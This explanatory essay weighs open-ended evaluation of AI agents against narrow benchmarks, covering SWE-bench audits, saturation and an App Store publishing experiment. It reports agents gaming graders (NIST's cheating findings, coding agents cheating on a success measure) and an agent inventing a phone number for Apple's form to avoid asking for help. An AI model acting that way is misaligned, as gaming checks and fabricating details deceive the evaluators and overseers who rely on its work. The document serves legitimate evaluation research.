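# Should AI evaluation favour broad open-ended testing over narrow benchmarks?

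## What is a broad open-ended test, and what is a narrow benchmark?

AI evaluation means giving AI systems tasks and judging the results to find out what the systems can do. Most evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Evaluators run a benchmark the same way on every system so that they can compare the scores. Since early 2025, researchers have also begun to give AI systems single long assignments, often in the real world, and to judge each system by reading the record of what it did. How much weight each kind of test deserves is disputed.

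A chemistry question and an app-building task show how different the two kinds of test can be. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) include a question about a three-step reaction. The AI system must classify each step and give an answer a few characters long in a prescribed notation. Only one answer is right, and a second AI model checks the response against an answer key. About a quarter of the exam's questions are multiple-choice, which makes them even simpler to check. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) instead told an AI system to build a simple app and publish it on Apple's App Store. The system had to write the program, obtain security certificates, put a privacy policy on a public web page, fill in Apple's compliance forms and wait days for a reviewer. There was no answer key, and many different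 apps would have counted as a success.

The system in the second case was an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it ran inside a scaffold called OpenClaw, software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. The result of such a test depends on both the model and the scaffold, since the same model with poorer tools might have failed.

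### Two distinctions

Humanity's Last Exam is about as broad as tests get, though the chemistry question alone may look narrow. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, including category theory, hummingbird anatomy and the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. The app task is narrower, because publishing an app is one piece of work in one trade.

Breadth and openness are separate properties. A broad test covers many subjects or kinds of work, while a narrow test covers one or a few. An open-ended test leaves the method or the acceptable result at least partly unspecified in advance, while a closed test specifies both. Phan and colleagues prohibited contributors from submitting open-ended questions.

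Some notation makes the separation clearer. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the average performance of a system π as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M.

M is the set of tasks, p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and R(π, μ) is the score of system π on that task. E is the expected value, which is needed because the same system may do better on one attempt than on the next. How broad a test is depends on M, and how open-ended it is depends mostly on R. On a closed test, the evaluator can define R beforehand, for example as one point if the answer matches the key. On an open-ended test, someone has to judge what a result is worth after seeing it.

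Every combination exists. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, gives GSM8K as an example of a narrow closed test. GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems with short answers that must match the key exactly. The best-known broad closed test is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice academic questions in many subjects. The app is a narrow open-ended test, and so is a February 2026 experiment in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents build a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Another is the shadow evaluation, used in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which an agent works on the research question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result.

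Broad open-ended tests are rarer than narrow benchmarks. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the essay version of a paper by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, describes one example, the AI Village, which the group AI Digest has run since April 2025. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and pursue varied goals, such as raising money for charity, organising an in-person event, and finding newsletter subscribers.

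| | Closed | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | GSM8K: school arithmetic problems, exact-match scoring | Publishing one app; building one compiler; a shadow evaluation in AI research |
| Broad | MMLU; Humanity's Last Exam | AI Village: charity fundraising, live events, word games, newsletters |

The line between the two is not sharp. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the example of GDPval, OpenAI's collection of long professional tasks. OpenAI designed it for experts to grade by hand, based on their opinion of the quality. Most people who report GDPval results now use a version graded by a language model, which has the same tasks but works much more like an ordinary benchmark.

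### From single questions to open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues arrange existing tests along a gradient with five levels. The first level is single-turn questions and answers, such as MMLU. These tests survey knowledge cheaply, but few people ask a model multiple-choice questions in ordinary use, and the leading models now score too high on many of these tests to be told apart. The second level is open-ended chat benchmarks such as WildBench, which uses requests from real users and accepts free-form replies. These benchmarks capture more of ordinary use, but only within one or a few exchanges.

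At the third level, the system begins to act. SWE-bench, an outcome-only agent benchmark, gives an agent a reported fault in a real software project and counts the repair as correct if the code then passes a set of tests. But the projects' maintainers would reject many of the repairs that pass. The fourth level keeps predefined tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and adds log analysis, in which evaluators read the record of the agent's steps to see how it succeeded or failed, and whether it earned its score by exploiting a flaw in the test.

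Kapoor and colleagues call the last level open-world evaluation. An agent attempts a long, messy, realistic task once or a few times, and people judge the attempts mainly by reading the logs. They may also step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a puzzle meant to keep automated programs off a website.

Kapoor and colleagues place a test at this level based on the overall pattern across five features, none of which is enough on its own: whether the setting is live, whether the work would take a person days or weeks, whether there are only a few tasks, whether people may intervene, and whether the judgement rests more on logs than on an average score. They call the first feature "openness", which is different from open-endedness. They include Carlini's compiler experiment even though it took place in a sandbox.

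Tests further along the gradient are not necessarily broader. If anything, they are narrower, because they cost more. The compiler cost about $20,000 and the app about $1,000, and nobody runs hundreds of such tasks as they would exam questions. The AI Village does cover varied work, but it costs roughly $50,000 a year. An argument for more open tests therefore doesn't by itself support broader ones, and anyone who wants both has to say who will pay for them.

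### What a score stands for

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the ability or property that a test is meant to measure. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, and its construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Few people care about the problems except as a measure of that reasoning, which nobody can observe directly the way they can measure a person's height.

Construct validity is how well a score reflects what the test is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains one way to check it. Several benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, including MATH, FrontierMath and questions from the AIME, an American school competition. If they all measure the same thing, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the others, and scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores on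 tests of something else. Psychologists call the two parts of this check convergent and discriminant validity, and have used them since the 1950s.

Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts performance outside the test. The AIME shows how it can fail. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, because contestants may not use calculators. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle large numbers, and Bean and colleagues noted in 2025 that language models struggled with these.

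Open-ended tests need validity as much as narrow benchmarks do. The compiler the agents wrote could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Admirers thought the agents had done months of expert engineering in days, while critics thought the result fell well short of what a competent compiler engineer would deliver. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a failure to state what the experiment was meant to measure. It was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified job, but weaker evidence that they can produce professional-quality software.

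### From Turing's game to task benchmarks

The idea of a broad open-ended test is older than the benchmark. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. (In the version that later became standard, the interrogator simply has to tell a machine from a human.)

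Turing's sample questions include a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge. He chose the question-and-answer format because, he wrote, it could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". But the interrogator could not demand practical demonstrations, which would have ruled out a task such as publishing an app.

The game has worked poorly as a measuring instrument. In 2014 organisers from the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene had passed, after it persuaded 33% of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Hernández-Orallo thought the publicity was preposterous, because simple chat programs had done something similar decades earlier. His deeper complaint is that the test measures resemblance to humans, so an intelligent system could fail it and an unintelligent one could pass. Turing had foreseen that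 an intelligent machine could fail. He pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and that a machine might likewise think in a way very unlike a person's.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit from a test of GPT-4, and only one participant mistook the model for a human. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, an experiment in Finnish from September 2026, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. This is no better than chance, so the model met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance. The experiments are about twenty months apart and in different languages, so they cannot show how much of the difference is due to better models. Temtsin's participants needed more than five minutes to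 decide, and GPT-4 might also have passed under a shorter limit.

Meanwhile, working researchers had taken a different approach, which Hernández-Orallo ties to a definition by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field. Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. On that view, it is natural to evaluate how well a system does a task, such as recognising speech, translating a text or winning at chess. Performance on a task is fairly easy to define, and rival groups can compare results. But a system can do the task without much intelligence of its own. Hernández-Orallo remarks that it was really the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue that beat Garry Kasparov. If the set of problems is small and public, a program can even recognise each one and look up a ready-made solution.

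In a 2014 lecture, which became the 2016 text, he therefore distinguished task-oriented evaluation from ability-oriented evaluation. Task-oriented evaluation measures how well a system does the job it was designed for. Ability-oriented evaluation tries to establish what a system can do or learn to do, including on problems it has never met. He held that specialised systems need the first kind and general systems need the second. Nearly every working AI system was specialised at the time. Today's language models are general, so a distinction that once interested a few theorists now matters for everyday testing. It only partly matches the distinction between open and closed tests, since an abstract puzzle from an intelligence test is meant to measure an ability but is as closed as any exam question.

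### Three positions

Some people want testing to become more open. Their central argument, developed by Kapoor and colleagues, is that developers can train towards any task precise enough for a benchmark, so scores can rise without a matching rise in ability. Sandboxes also leave out the complications of real work. Benchmarks can also understate ability, as when a capable agent fails because of a trivial problem on a web page.

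Others want tests that are narrower and better made. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define exactly what they mean to measure, test its components separately, control for unrelated skills such as following a fussy answer format, and sample questions that represent the whole range of the task. On this view, the problem with existing benchmarks is careless construction, which a vaguer test would make worse. In *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, McPherson (2021) argues that single tasks with human judges are slow, costly and subjective, and that a bare pass or fail cannot separate two systems of similar ability. McPherson instead proposes a standardised battery of tasks, often from several domains, so the argument supports closed tests more than narrow ones.

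A third group, including Kapoor and colleagues, would combine the two. Kapoor and colleagues present open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks and concede that they cannot cleanly rank models, since the same agent's results may vary more from run to run than two agents' results differ from each other. Open tasks would show what an agent can do at its best and what benchmarks miss, while benchmarks would still measure averages and trends.

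Much of the disagreement is about whether a precise test can stay valid once developers train for it, and whether evaluators can draw a general conclusion from reading a few attempts closely. It also matters whether there is a general ability that a broad test could measure.

The choice between broad tests and narrow benchmarks affects both developers and regulators. Developers improve what they measure, and Kapoor and colleagues give an example from medicine in which a model gains marks on multiple-choice questions by always guessing, a habit that does harm when a doctor relies on the model. Regulators may act at the wrong time, because policy analysts already cite benchmark trends as evidence of how fast AI is advancing. If the trends overstate what systems can do in practice, rules may come too early or aim at the wrong thing. If they understate it, institutions lose time they needed to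 prepare.

Buyers need to know whether a model can do a specific task, such as analysing a particular kind of document, but broad scores show only that it is good in general. *How Do You Measure AI?*, a Communications of the ACM article written when GPT-4o was OpenAI's best model, compares buyers to someone who faces a group of Olympic champions without knowing anyone's sport. An open-ended test may not help either if it covers somebody else's work. Columbia University computer scientist Lydia Chilton gives the example of a sales email. A model can write one that looks just as it should, but the sender needs to know whether anyone replied.

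## What do narrow benchmarks measure well, and when do their scores mislead?

The original version of SWE-bench, the set of software repairs described above, is a narrow test because every task is to fix a fault in a program written in Python. AI companies adopted SWE-bench and its successors as a standard measure of how well their models could program. In 2026 OpenAI, which had built one of those successors and recommended another, gave up on both.

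### How evaluators build and run a benchmark

SWE-bench's tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss bugs. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task pairs a bug reported in one of 12 public projects with the change a programmer made to fix it. The AI system receives only the bug report and the code from before the fix.

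The designers then decide what counts as a right answer. A repair can take many forms, so SWE-bench uses automatic tests instead of an answer key. Some of these tests fail on the faulty code and pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the rest of the program still works. The system isn't shown the tests and gets credit only if its repair passes all of them.

Many designers put less work into their tasks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3% consisted entirely of data from easily available datasets. Only 17.1% included tasks picked at random from a defined range. A benchmark's tasks are a sample from the set M introduced earlier, and a sample chosen for convenience may be a poor guide to the rest of M. Most of the benchmarks (81.3%) used a simple scoring method, exact match with a key, for at least some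 answers.

The evaluator also limits time, attempts and computation. GDPx, a test of long professional assignments released in November 2026, allows eight hours per task by default, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. Many models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, a combined score from nine tests. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort added 23 points to its index score and increased its cost per task from $0.98 to $10.04, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*.

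Running a model at a higher effort setting does not always raise its benchmark score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.7% on a programming benchmark at low effort, 89.8% at high effort and 88.4% at maximum. The testers found that the highest settings tended to produce more complex programs with more errors. A published score therefore describes a model at one setting, and two evaluators who use different settings have not really run the same test.

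A combined score also depends on how the results are weighted. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average in which knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter. Other weights might well change the ranking, since no model came first on all nine tests in version 5.

### What a shared test is good for

The statistician David Donoho gives benchmarks much of the credit for the success of machine learning. *50 Years of Data Science* (Donoho, 2017) describes the Common Task Framework, which has three parts: a public set of labelled training examples, competitors who use them to work out a rule for predicting labels, and a referee who runs each rule on hidden examples and automatically reports its accuracy. Donoho called this framework, combined with a culture of predictive modelling, the "secret sauce" of machine learning. In *Data Science at the Singularity*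 (2023), he argued more broadly that a field advances fast once its researchers can build on each other's work almost immediately, and that making this possible took decades of effort by data scientists in many disciplines.

A shared test can also settle arguments. In 1987, a speech recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), that result helped cause a long slump in AI funding. In 2012, a neural network far outperformed its rivals at classifying photographs in the ImageNet benchmark, and interest returned. Both results were hard to dismiss because the competing methods were tested on the same data.

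The computer scientist Moritz Hardt finds it odd that benchmarks worked at all, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Statisticians advise researchers to lock test data away, because anyone who can check a score repeatedly can adjust a system until it fits those particular examples, but machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet.

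Benchmarks for language models have moved even further from Donoho's description. Each developer now trains on its own data instead of a common set of examples, and most tests are no longer hidden. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks, of which 56 were public. Donoho's history is good evidence for contests with a hidden test and a well-defined task, such as recognising speech, but weaker evidence for public benchmarks that any developer may have trained on.

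Even so, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that benchmarks are cheap enough for developers to run throughout a model's development to see whether a change has helped. The European Union's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk.

Scores are hard to compare across years because the tests keep changing. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score in the Artificial Analysis index fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026, when the company replaced three of the index's tests. The drop came from the change of tests rather than any decline in the models. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, because the leading models were scoring close to the maximum. The company has since built a separate Progress Index,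 which places models released since November 2022 on one scale.

Narrow tests are most useful when they expose a particular weakness. Claude Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index in July 2026 with 61 points. But its hallucination rate had risen by 14 percentage points to 50% on AA-Omniscience, a component of the index that checks whether a model's factual claims are true, because it answered more often when it was unsure. The overall score did not reveal this. By October, its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, had the best result on AA-Omniscience.

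### The case for tests of a single use

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Benchmarks as Microscopes* that evaluators should go much further in this direction. Their central example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline did not offer, which a court then made the airline pay. The chatbot presumably ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, and GPT-3.5 had scored close to the best models of its time on general benchmarks. Saxon and colleagues think it unlikely that any general score could have predicted the mistake, but a test of whether the chatbot kept to the airline's policy might have revealed it.

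Saxon and colleagues set three conditions for a useful test. It should be constrained, meaning experts in the work can state the limits a good system must stay within. It should be dynamic, with new cases generated for each run so that a model cannot memorise them. And a customer should be able to run it on their own system under their own rules. For the airline, a second language model could play a prankster, a panicked traveller or someone trying to get a discount, and a program could check each reply against the written policy. They want a separate profession to build such tests, much as specialist firms took over making microscopes from the scientists who used them.

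The argument is strongest for a company with one job to fill and rules it can write down, and weaker where nobody can list the rules in advance. It also has a drawback, as Donoho's history shows. If every airline writes its own test, researchers have no common score to compete over. Saxon and colleagues themselves ask whether any collection of constrained tests will ever be large enough to satisfy critics.

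In 2024 they complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept reporting the same few general tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K. Practice has since moved part of the way towards their position. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's charts for its November 2026 models included BenchCAD, Terminal-Bench-Science and Automation Bench. But these are still fixed tests chosen by the developer, and customers cannot add their own rules to them.

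### How scores come out too high

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions, answers or close copies of them appear in a model's training data. This is hard to avoid when designers take tasks from public websites, since developers train models on the same websites.

OpenAI found a great deal of contamination in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench it released in 2024. In a 2026 audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. GPT-5.2 reproduced one official fix from a short fragment of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID number.

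The audit also covered 138 of the 500 tasks, ones that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed. In one, the automatic tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

Flawed tasks normally lower scores, but with contamination they raise the scores of models that have seen the answers, because those models can recall details of the original repair that no one could work out from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if no model could pass them without having seen the answers, the highest score without contamination would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. At that level, further gains could easily come from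 memory, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Training on similar tasks can raise a score even if no test question leaks. Companies now train models by having them attempt huge numbers of automatically graded tasks, which look much like benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues note that Harbor, a leading platform for evaluating agents, is also used to train them.

In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis based 60% of the score on private questions or hidden answers. The gap between the leader and the best model with downloadable (or soon to be downloadable) weights grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 concluded that the change had removed points that models had earned by training on public questions. That may be right, but the new version also gave more weight to long agent tasks, and weaker models may be worse at those.

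Agents can also get credit without doing the task. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched the records of its past evaluations for examples. In a 2025 report on the search, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what evaluators meant to measure and what they set up. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive. In some cases the agent found the solution, for instance on the internet. In others it satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

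Cheating accounted for at least 0.3% of attempts on a set of security puzzles, a similar share on SWE-bench Verified, and at least 4.8% on an internal security test. The smaller rates would barely change a ranking, but 4.8% often exceeds the gap between leading models. The risk grows with the tools an agent has, because being able to run programs and search the web gives it many more ways to reach a passing score. NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cases and suggests using AI tools to search the logs.

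A score can mislead even when the system earned it fairly. Davis (2018) observed in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* that exams for people leave out what everybody knows. For example, no physics exam checks whether a student knows that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag. An examiner can safely assume such knowledge in a student who passes, but not in a machine. Language models have since learned a lot of everyday knowledge from text, so Davis's examples are dated. But the inference he criticised, from a good exam result to the abilities that usually go with it in people, is still unsafe.

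### How scores come out too low

The simplest cause of a misleadingly low score is a small budget. Evaluators cannot spend thousands of dollars on each task in a benchmark with hundreds of them, so a model may score well below what it could achieve with more time and money. Claude Opus 5.5's 23-point range in scores came from changing the effort setting alone.

Incidental obstacles, such as a limit on how many requests a website accepts, also lower scores, because nobody can step in to help across hundreds of automated runs. Safety measures can too. GDPx found that filters meant to block dangerous requests lowered some models' scores on security, biology and alignment tasks. The lower scores are right for a customer who will use the model with its filters on, but they underestimate what the model could do without them, which a government may want to know.

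Broken tasks lower scores too, and they can distort a benchmark in both directions at once. After giving up on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

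A system that scores 80.3% has failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, so if roughly 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of these passes. Human reviewers found that for 9.4% of the benchmark, the main fault was that an incomplete repair could pass. Copying may explain more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Good work was also rejected on other tasks. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable as written. The wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel out, but nobody can tell from the score by how much.

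### When the leaders all score the same

Saturation is the state of a benchmark on which the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues measured it in 60 text-based benchmarks, using the scores of the top five models on each. Their index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is roughly the gap that chance alone would produce. S is near 1 when the top five scores are much closer together than SE, and near 0 when they are far apart.

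Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more, which the researchers count as high saturation. The index measures how closely the leading models' scores cluster, and they can cluster at a low score if the models all stop improving at about the same point. A high index therefore doesn't show that models have mastered the skill being tested.

The figure also depends on how test size is counted. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as though it had only √n when they calculate SE. If the best model scores 90% on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 88%, the index is about 0.96 with this adjustment, which is very high, and about 0.36 without it. When the researchers counted every question instead, the order of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. "Nearly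 half" is therefore a rough figure, and the comparisons between benchmarks are more reliable.

Some popular remedies for saturation made no visible difference. Benchmarks that required free-form answers were as saturated as those with fixed choices, so a more open answer format does not keep a test useful for longer. This is not evidence about long real-world tasks, which are much more open-ended. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but the sample included only four, far too few to rule out a benefit. Benchmarks in several languages looked more durable, but they were also about 16 months newer on average, which may explain the difference.

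Larger tests were less saturated, partly because more questions make SE smaller, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. Longer tests are still useful because they can detect smaller differences. Expert-made benchmarks were also less saturated than others of similar age. One of the study's examples was ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, but Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a later version, ARC-AGI-3, in September 2026. Expert design seems to delay saturation, but for less time as models improve.

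Akhtar and colleagues suggest that breadth also helps, citing BIG-Bench, a very large and varied collection of tasks. But their study does not test this idea, because they left BIG-Bench out of the 60 benchmarks they studied for lack of usable score data.

### Would better benchmarks fix this?

A defender of benchmarks can reply that these are faults of workmanship, and the workmanship could certainly improve. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, and it counted as evidence if the designers simply argued that their tasks matched what users wanted. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so a designer who gave evidence of validity and compared results statistically would be ahead of most of the field. These percentages are approximate, because two reviewers reading the same article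 agreed only moderately.

OpenAI's experience shows the limits of careful checking. For SWE-bench Verified, three software engineers checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and only 500 were kept. The flaws they missed did little harm while models were also failing most of the sound tasks. As models improved, flawed tasks made up a growing share of those still unsolved, so the benchmark became less accurate just as the scores became most interesting. OpenAI endorsed SWE-Bench Pro as the better benchmark, but withdrew that endorsement about five months later.

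Some faults are getting easier to fix. OpenAI used AI agents to look for broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, and they found 200, close to the 249 found by a much more laborious human review. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing AI, because tests written for a particular repair often reject other valid repairs. Private questions reduce contamination, and evaluators can search logs for cheating and report scores at several budgets.

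Constantly renewing a benchmark is a less certain remedy. In a dynamic benchmark, people keep adding questions that current models get wrong, so the test should become harder as models improve. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that Hardt's group has proved that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds.

Training on similar tasks is the one problem that better benchmark design can't remove. Once developers know what kind of task a benchmark contains, they can make thousands like it, however carefully the designers guard the real ones. How much this matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. If an airline trains an agent on simulated complaints and it then follows the airline's policy in new ones, the training has worked. But the same score can mislead someone who takes it as evidence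 that the agent can be trusted with a different job.

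## What do open-ended evaluations show that benchmarks miss?

Kapoor and colleagues argue for open-world evaluation partly because developers find it much harder to train a model for a job whose obstacles appear only after the work starts.

The five features used to identify an open-ended evaluation tend to occur together. A live setting contains obstacles that no designer planned, such as a login check that blocks automated programs. In a job that would take a person days or weeks, an agent has time to lose track of what it was doing. Evaluators can run only a few such jobs, so they read each log closely instead of averaging hundreds of scores. Having few runs to watch also lets them step in when something irrelevant to the test stops the agent.

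Anthropic used agents to find security flaws in the Firefox browser, but mainly to get the flaws fixed. Kapoor and colleagues would treat such work, however impressive, as an evaluation only if someone had systematically documented the agent's role in it.

### Why look for the most an agent can do?

A benchmark usually reports an average over many tasks. An open-world evaluation looks for an upper bound, the most an agent can do when it has plenty of money and someone to help it past irrelevant obstacles. The two can be far apart. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

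1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent that succeeds 5% of the time scores poorly on a benchmark, but in 60 attempts it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This doesn't much help a customer who needs the job done on the first try, but it may be enough for a spammer who wants to fill a shop with junk.

Kapoor and colleagues want to know the upper bound of what agents can do because whatever an agent can do today under favourable conditions may soon be cheap and common. They concede that one success is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again. They recommend also reporting success over many attempts or per dollar spent, where evaluators can afford it.

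Open-ended evaluations now differ from benchmarks less in total cost than in how much evaluators spend on each task and how closely they read what the agent did. Benchmarks can also be expensive to run. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that evaluating several agents on the ExploitBench benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### Ten days in Apple's queue

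In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues started CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), a project to run open-world evaluations regularly. Its first experiment was the App Store task described earlier. The team deliberately asked for a simple app because many benchmarks already test whether agents can write code, but few test whether they can handle the accounts, certificates, forms and reviewers involved in publishing an app.

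The team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a virtual Mac with wide permissions and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail, and told it that it was taking part in an evaluation. They had already done two dry runs to find faults in the scaffold, stopping before submitting anything to Apple. The preparation took about eight hours of human work and $50.

The agent then built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it with all the paperwork in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple took ten days to decide, and the agent's status checks during that time accounted for about $975 of the roughly $1,000 total. Much of this cost was avoidable, since the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual thirty. Partway through the wait, without being prompted to save money, the agent handed the checks to helper agents and began keeping shorter notes. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour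 to $3.

People stepped in five times. Four of the interventions had causes outside the agent: the scaffold crashed and needed a restart, Apple's software blocks automated clicks on two-factor login prompts, and the team had reserved the final release for a human. The agent caused the other one when it could not find login details it had already received and asked for help. After a hint from a team member, it found a stored key that made the login unnecessary.

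An automatic grader that checked only whether the app reached the store would have recorded a success. It would have missed a sound switch that does nothing and a screenshot with visible formatting errors, both of which got past Apple's reviewers. It would also have missed that the agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, using a range reserved for fiction, even though it had asked for help with the login details. The team discovered this only when they read the logs. They had told the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, and they suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number.

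Some of these findings did not need a live test. Evaluators can also read logs from a sandbox, and the agent might have entered the same made-up number in a mock version of Apple's form. The live test added Apple's actual decision and real obstacles, including the two-factor prompts. A benchmark designer would have had to build around those prompts or wrongly count them as the agent's failures. But Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment could not show how the agent would have answered one.

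### A compiler and a shop

Kapoor and colleagues survey ten open-world evaluations run between February 2025 and March 2026. Two of them, Carlini's C compiler and a small shop in Anthropic's office, had very different results.

The agents built the compiler in two weeks. It could compile the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the game Doom, and it passed 99% of a demanding set of tests for GCC, a long-established compiler. But the code it produced was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the compiler's own code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one bug tended to break something that had worked.

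From June 2025, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed the shop's stock, set prices and dealt with customers. It made heavy losses through poor planning, hallucinated facts and excessive discounts. Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, then expanded the experiment with newer models, and the shop began to make a weekly profit. Even so, journalists from the Wall Street Journal talked the agent into giving its stock away.

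The compiler agents had a large set of existing tests, so they could check whether each change had made things better or worse. The shopkeeper had no such check, and some of its customers were trying to fool it. A benchmark can simulate such customers, but only with tricks its designers have thought of. The contrast is partly due to the models, since the shop's losses came from an older model and newer ones did better.

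Existing tests also helped elsewhere in the survey. An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild most of Next.js, a popular web framework, in about a week for $1,100, and critics pointed out that much of the success depended on the framework's own tests. But agents can also game tests. When two coding agents tried, on their own, to train a neural network to act as a general-purpose computer, both cheated on the measure of success. One of them did the job properly when a person guided it.

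Most of these accounts come from the people who ran the experiments, who in several cases worked for the company whose product was being tested. Few outsiders have checked the accounts.

### Two unpublished papers

Judging the quality of research is more subjective than checking whether an app is in the store. A few AI-written papers have passed peer review at AI conferences, but this is limited evidence of quality because reviewers often disagree and a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), the second CRUX study, therefore used the shadow evaluation described earlier. The agent worked on questions from unpublished papers, so it could not look up the findings, and the papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded its work.

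The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The question from one was whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The question from the other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone has the right answers for that data. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach.

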